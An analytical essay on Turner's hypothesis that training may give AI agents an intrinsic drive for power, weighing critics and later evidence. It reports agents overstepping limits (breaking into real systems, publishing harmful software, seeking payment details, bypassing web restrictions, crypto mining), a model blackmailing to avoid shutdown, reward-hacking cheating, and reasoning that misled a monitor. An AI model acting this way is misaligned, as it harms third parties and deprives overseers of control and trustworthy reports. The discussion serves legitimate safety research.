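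In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that their models were about as sycophantic before reinforcement learning as after, perhaps because people on the internet often talk to others who agree with them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of sycophancy. OpenAI's account of an unusually flattering ChatGPT update in 2025 better supports Turner's explanation, because it cited changes in the reward signal.

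These findings may not all concern the same thing. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "sycophancy" for agreeing with false claims, for excessive praise and for withholding criticism. Training on approval could cause one of these without the others.

Even if Turner is right about sycophancy, the parallel gives only limited support to premise 6. Flattery earns reward directly because it pleases the person giving the rating. A power-seeking model is rewarded for completing its task, and gaining more resources than the task needs may not increase that reward. Turner's conclusion is also about motive, whereas a chatbot that flatters everyone is sycophantic whatever its reasons. Sycophancy makes it more plausible that training can instil unwanted habits that help a model score well, but it does not show that such habits will serve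 the AI itself.

### Two predictions

Turner predicts that "relative to other goals, agentic systems are easy to steer to seek power", and adds in a footnote that present-day chatbots are similarly easier to steer towards sycophancy than away from it. Turner also predicts that agents will seek power in situations unlike those they trained on, but in ways that "don't seem to be part of larger power-seeking plans".

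The predictions cover systems built within three years of the post, by about November 2027. Turner set this limit so that nobody could defend the hypothesis indefinitely by saying that the behaviour had not happened yet. He acknowledged that the predictions were vague but thought them better than none, and he accepted that their failure would be at least some evidence against the hypothesis.

The prediction about steering would be easier to test if it named a method and a set of goals to compare with power. Steering could mean changing an agent's instructions, retraining it or altering its internal activity, and power might be an easy goal by one method and a hard one by another. Even if a model were easy to steer towards power, the reason might simply be that its training data contained so much about it. The prediction about unplanned power-seeking is a better test. If an agent seeks power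 only as a means to its goals, its acquisitions should usually have some recognisable use, whereas an intrinsic drive should produce some that have none, although an observer who sees no plan may have missed it.

### Supervising the computation

Developers usually train agents with either outcome supervision, which judges results (for example, whether a program passes its tests), or process supervision, which judges how the agent worked (for example, whether the code looks good). Turner worries that the self-serving motive and the loyal one can produce the same actions, in which case both kinds of supervision reward them equally.

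*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of language models on science benchmarks, illustrates the weakness of judging a model only by its outcomes. If a model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and a guessed answer earns the same reward as a derived one. The study conjectures that this is why models learn such shortcuts, and suggests penalising them as well as checking the answer. That could work for shortcuts, because a guess and a derivation look different when written out. It may not work for motives, because the AI that copies itself says it is protecting its service to the user, as a loyal AI might.

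Judging outcomes still helps when the motives lead to different actions. If an agent transfers money to its own wallet and the user notices, a penalty will weaken the circuits behind the theft without weakening a task circuit that was inactive at the time. The cases are difficult when the agent acts the same way from either motive, or when its overseers cannot see the difference.

Turner therefore proposes "computational supervision", which would base the training signal on the model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while it works. If the two motives produce different activations, developers could reward an action when it comes from the loyal motive and penalise the same action when it comes from the self-serving one. Turner leaves the details for another time. Developers would need to know which activations correspond to which motive, and to make sure that training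 did not teach the model to hide the unwanted motive from their detector.

Turner later worked on a method that trains a model's activations, though for a different purpose. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training and tested it on sycophancy and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. The method uses pairs of prompts. One prompt asks a question plainly, and the other adds something that ought not to matter, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. Training minimises

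E[‖h(prompt with addition) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²]

Here h denotes the activations of the model in training, h₀ those of the original model, and E an average over the network's layers and the text that both prompts end with. The model learns to process the question as if the addition were not there.

A preliminary test suggested that this could work. In a small model, Gemma 2 2B, the researchers replaced the activations for the altered prompt with those for the plain one. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%.

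They compared the new method with a simpler one that trains the model to give the same written response to both prompts. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, but the simpler one was much better at preventing jailbreaks. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on responses and 38.1% after training on activations. But the model answered 88.3% of harmless requests that look dangerous after training on activations, compared with 75.5% after training on responses. Irpan and colleagues had expected training on activations to be either too difficult or much more effective, and concluded that they were wrong.

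Training on responses reduced sycophancy even though it moved the activations for the paired prompts further apart, so two models can improve in the same way while working differently inside. This supports Turner's point that behaviour does not reveal the computation behind it. But supervising activations was no better than supervising responses against sycophancy, and was worse against jailbreaks. The researchers could also use the plain prompt as an example of the activations they wanted. Turner's proposed computational supervision of motives would lack that advantage, because nobody has a comparable example of how an agent's activations should look when it seeks power only for its user.

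### Training history instead of counting

The post does not mention the power-seeking theorems, although LessWrong files it with Turner's posts about them under the tag *Power Seeking (AI)*. In the earlier work, Turner and colleagues asked what would be optimal under most reward functions, and Turner and Tadepalli asked the same kind of question about the parameters of other decision-makers. In the post, Turner follows one agent through training and asks which circuits its rewards have strengthened, rather than counting possible goals.

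This argument avoids Turner's two main objections to his earlier work because it treats reward as reinforcement and does not assume that goals are random. But unlike the theorems, it is not a proof. A critic can check the theorems' exact conditions, as Ofer did with Pac-Man, whereas the new premises rely on imprecise words such as "many" and "likely", and whether they hold depends on how developers train their agents.

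The new argument still depends on part of the old one. Premises 3 and 4 are plausible only because resources help with so many tasks, which is the observation behind instrumental convergence. Turner also did not withdraw the claim that agents may seek power as a means to other goals. The Alignment Forum summary describes the intrinsic preference as coming "in addition to whatever instrumental drives they gain".

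An intrinsic drive for power could persist where an instrumental one would stop. An agent that wants computing time only to finish an experiment has no reason to buy more once the experiment is over, and an agent with no long-term goals has little reason to accumulate power that would be useful only years later. An agent with an intrinsic drive could do both, because it does not need a use for the power it gains.

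## Readers' objections and the evidence since, 2024 to 2026

The November 2024 post drew less attention than some of Turner's earlier work. By May 2025 it had about 40 points and five comments on LessWrong, while the announcement of the 2022 retargetability paper, also listed on the tag page *Power Seeking (AI)*, had 172 points. Turner had said that he did not generally read or answer comments there, so readers got his side of the main exchange second-hand.

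The main objection came from gwern, who commented under the summary that Turner posted to the Alignment Forum as TurnTrout. Gwern saw no difference between an intrinsic drive for power and the familiar instrumental one. An agent that handles unpredictable requests from billions of people should keep some savings and buy a little extra computing time, gwern argued, even if it can't say what they are for. People buy insurance for the same reason. Gwern added that every agent must at some level stop deliberating and act, so the drive could still be instrumental even if the circuits behind it push towards power without any further reason. Gwern compared this to muscles, which simply fire when signalled even though the movement serves a purpose.

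Gwern also thought that both of Turner's predictions had already come true and that the older view explained them. In Gwern's view, language models are easy to steer in general, and "arguably" most of what they do is follow useful habits that belong to no larger plan.

If both theories predict the same result, observing it cannot favour either. This is a serious problem for Turner's prediction about unplanned power-seeking. It is less serious for his prediction about steering, because he claimed that models would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and this does not follow from their being easy to steer towards any goal.

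Another reader sent Turner part of gwern's comment and paraphrased his reply. Turner said gwern had understood the opposite of what he meant. He said the subshards are not little agents with a plan and, in the reader's paraphrase, are "just seeking power, just 'cuz". He conceded that his word "prioritize" might have confused people. Someone, evidently gwern, responded that this made no sense without rereading many of Turner's posts, and that somebody else might explain it better.

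Turner and Gwern may have agreed more than they realised, since Gwern had also denied that an agent could consist of smaller agents all the way down. In his reply, Turner explained what he meant by an intrinsic drive, but not how an agent with one would behave differently.

Another commenter came closer to answering that question, comparing the AI to someone who owns only a hammer. The commenter suggested that seeking power has worked so often that the AI does it even on tasks where it does not help. The commenter still called this instrumental, but such an AI would behave differently from one that correctly judged when seeking power would help.

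### What would separate the two views

Suppose that spare computing time costs 1 unit and has a 5% chance of preventing a loss of 10 units. It saves 0.5 units on average, less than it costs, so an agent that cares only about the average result would buy it only if the chance were above 10%. An agent that buys it at 5% has a bias that the task does not explain.

The bias need not be a desire for power, however. The agent might exaggerate the risk, for instance because it trained on tasks where the risk was higher. Suppose it buys whenever

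10kp + v > c

Here p is the true probability of the loss, c is the price, k is the factor by which the agent exaggerates the probability, and v is how much it values having computing time for its own sake. An unbiased agent has k = 1 and v = 0. At p = 5% and c = 1, an agent with k = 3 and v = 0 buys, because 1.5 is more than 1. An agent with k = 1 and v = 0.6 also buys, because 1.1 is more than 1, so an observer who sees only one purchase can't tell which of the two agents made it.

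An experimenter could tell the two kinds of agent apart by removing the risk, informing the agent, and cutting the price to 0.5. The agent that exaggerates risks would then have no reason to buy computing time, while the one that values computing time at 0.6 would still buy it.

Habit is harder to rule out, because an agent might keep buying out of habit even when there is no risk. An experimenter could test for this by blocking the usual way of buying. An agent with only a habit should mostly repeat what worked in training, while an agent that wants computing time should look for another way to get it. Acquisitions after the task has ended are informative only if the agent knows that no other task will follow, since otherwise gwern's point about insurance still applies. To learn whether the agent wants power for itself, the experimenter could let it choose between storing a resource in the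 user's account and in its own.

### Keys and chests

An experiment earlier than Turner's post came close to this design. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to open chests in a maze. Only opening chests earned reward, and each opening used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes reversed that ratio, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the on-screen display of its inventory.

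An agent would behave this way if it had come to value keys for their own sake and not just as a means. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent encountered them more often than it received reward. But the agent might only have had a habit of collecting keys, since nothing in training had taught it to stop. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that other goals could explain the behaviour in their experiments. Moreover, keys in a maze give an agent no power over anyone.

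*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game to distinguish a goal that rewards only chests from one that also rewards keys. Mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly distinguish the two goals, but mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests barely do. Similarly, how an agent behaves when computing time is scarce shows little about what it would do with plenty.

Thorstad doubts that capable language models would make such a crude mistake. He expects goals to go wrong in fewer ways as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. He asked GPT-4o about collecting keys and ignoring chests, and got the answer that the strategy was "inefficient and suboptimal". He also points out that in no known case has a goal gone wrong in this way nearly as badly as a catastrophe would require.

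Another game in the 2021 study partly supports him. The agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin always was during training, and it usually ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but varying the levels in many other ways had not helped. To reduce power-seeking in the same way, developers would need to train agents on tasks where extra resources are available but useless. Being able to explain a mistake also doesn't prevent it. In Turner's strong case, the AI takes more power while giving sensible-sounding reasons.

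*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how such preferences build up during training. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, twelve on one goal and the rest on two goals in turn. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

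They gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability that the agent prefers A to B as 1/(1 + e^(−(score(A) − score(B)))). In about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Nothing in training had required the agents to have such consistent preferences.

Values from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents came to value that feature more, and valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. This is plausibly because an agent that already reaches its goal by following the shape has little left to learn from reward about the colour.

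This result gives some support to the idea that a general drive for power could crowd out narrower ones. But a loyal motive that formed first might persist in the same way, and an experiment with colours and shapes cannot show which motive would prevail in a language model.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which real systems then installed. It had needed to open an account, and first looked for cryptocurrency and payment details to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service that worked.

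The model tried to acquire money without permission, but the money had an obvious use, so the attempt looks instrumental. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. The case also doesn't show whether the model was trying to finish the exercise or to get a good score, since finishing was how it would score well. The agents in METR's report differed in this respect because they seemed to be investigating the scoring itself.

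Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incident of similar severity. It did not look for agents that reserved slightly too much computing time, so it could easily have missed Turner's weak case.

The incident resembles Turner's strong case in how the model reasoned. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to take them as evidence of a real system. When researchers edited the transcript to make the simulation less believable, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Its reasoning also persuaded one of Anthropic's automated monitors that no real harm was occurring. Turner had warned that a model giving feedback on its own conduct might miss its motivated reasoning.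 In this case, though, the reasoning served the task rather than a wish for power.

Anthropic also looked for the source of this reasoning in its training. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued, and extra alignment training reduced them. This is mild evidence against a simple version of Turner's mechanism, in which each rewarded task strengthens the bad habit. But Anthropic measured biased reasoning, not power-seeking, and did not find a definite cause. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

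Claude overstepped in other settings too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Going beyond the permitted area can help a model complete a hacking exercise, so these actions are not evidence of an intrinsic drive.

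The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were less severe. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Most of these actions count as power-seeking if "power" is defined broadly enough to include gaining access by evading a restriction. But the model was trying to reach the data and web pages themselves, and Anthropic did not describe it gathering access for later use. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

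There is also some evidence of restraint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent tests run inside the company's own sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent. The review found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources, although models had used mistakes people had made in configuring the sandbox.

A case at Alibaba would fit Turner's prediction about unplanned power-seeking better if the first account were reliable. The developers of an agent called ROME reported that a firewall had detected suspicious traffic from their training servers. They said the agent had used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a remote connection to an outside computer. Its instructions had not asked for either, and its tasks did not need them. The developers called this behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of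 training but did not say what it was instrumental for. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the behaviour to warnings that AI systems with very different missions would share instrumental goals.

On LessWrong, a user called sfv thought the agent might have been trying to escape. Someone replied that it might instead have installed a malicious software package. The remote connection would have been almost useless to an agent already inside Alibaba's cloud, but very useful to an outside attacker. According to a later statement, which another commenter attributed to Alibaba, a model was investigating unusual processor use for a security audit and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner, with no effect outside an isolated sandbox. This is hard to reconcile with the developers' first account of outgoing traffic and diverted computing power. One reader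 also thought the model responsible might have been a different one that was producing training data for ROME. The case supports neither theory until somebody establishes which model acted and what its task was.

### Power-seeking as a role

Some behaviour that looks like a drive may be imitation. The Jerusalem Post described 2025 tests in which Claude Opus 4 worked in a simulated company and faced either replacement or a conflict between its goals. It resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios. In one run, it learned from emails that it might be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair.

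Anthropic later concluded that the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The results had seemed to fit the older theory, since an agent that wants to finish its work has an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown. If Anthropic is right, rewards for gaining power did not create the behaviour, though they might strengthen similar behaviour that a model had already learned from text.

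In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out an argument much like Turner's without discussing him. In this argument, an AI trained on many different tasks learns that power helps with most of them and generalises the lesson. It then develops either an "inherent tendency to seek power" or a way of reasoning about each task that leads it to seek power as a means. These correspond to Turner's intrinsic and instrumental drives. Amodei presents both as part of an argument that is at least 20 years old, which lends some support to gwern's feeling that Turner's version was not new.

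Amodei thinks power-seeking is possible but rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce it. He says people who make this claim mistake a vague conceptual argument for "definitive proof" and wrongly assume that an AI pursues one narrow goal. He thinks models learn many humanlike personas from text, and later training mostly selects among them. That training can also teach a model how to do its work, so the model doesn't have to work out the means itself.

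Turner's argument does not depend on a single goal, because shard theory assumes that an agent has many motives. The objection about teaching methods is stronger, because if developers train an agent to work in approved ways, it will take fewer power-seeking actions for reward to strengthen.

Amodei also suggests that power-seeking could itself be a persona. An AI might be power-hungry because it learned that personality from fiction, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than the mastermind's goals. This would be intrinsic power-seeking that does not depend on past rewards for gaining power. If Amodei is right, the tendency should be present before the model trains on tasks that reward gaining power, and it should change with the role the model is playing. Turner's explanation implies that the tendency should grow as training rewards the model for gaining power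 that proves useful. Researchers could test this by comparing copies of a model saved at different stages of training, but none of the incident reports did this for power-seeking.

An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) is relevant to how the same rewards can strengthen different motives. As Amodei describes it, Claude was trained in real production environments where it could cheat but had been told not to. It learned to cheat and then began to misbehave in other ways, as though it had decided it was a "bad person". The company solved this by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help researchers understand the environments, so that cheating no longer implied that the model was bad.

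The experiment supports Turner's point that an action can come from different motives and that it matters which one training strengthens. It also suggests a simpler remedy than supervising a model's internal activity: developers could tell an agent during training that it may acquire resources, and for whom, so that the reward might strengthen its loyalty. But the experiment was about cheating, and an agent that buys computing time with permission has less reason to see itself as bad.

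### Turner's failed steering project

In January 2025 Turner, writing as TurnTrout, added a failed prediction to a public list of his mistakes. It concerned steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Turner had assumed that a language model has a truthful "mode" that is not always strongly active, and that a steering vector could make it more active.

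Steering vectors seemed to work at first. On an early version of Google's Gemini 1.5, they raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by more than 10%, and the model kept most of its other abilities. On the next version, written instructions worked much better than before and the vectors did not outperform them, so the project ended. Turner called the result "slight negative evidence" against shard theory and conceded that another safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had been more right than he was.

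"Slight" seems fair, because the newer model might have had a truthful mode that instructions activated just as well, and because the argument about power depends mainly on what reward strengthens, not on whether a vector can improve a test score. But the result is a reason for caution about Turner's proposal to supervise a model's internal activity, which also relies on finding a motive inside the network and changing it usefully. The result is little evidence for or against his prediction that agents are easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, since the project did not compare power with anything else.
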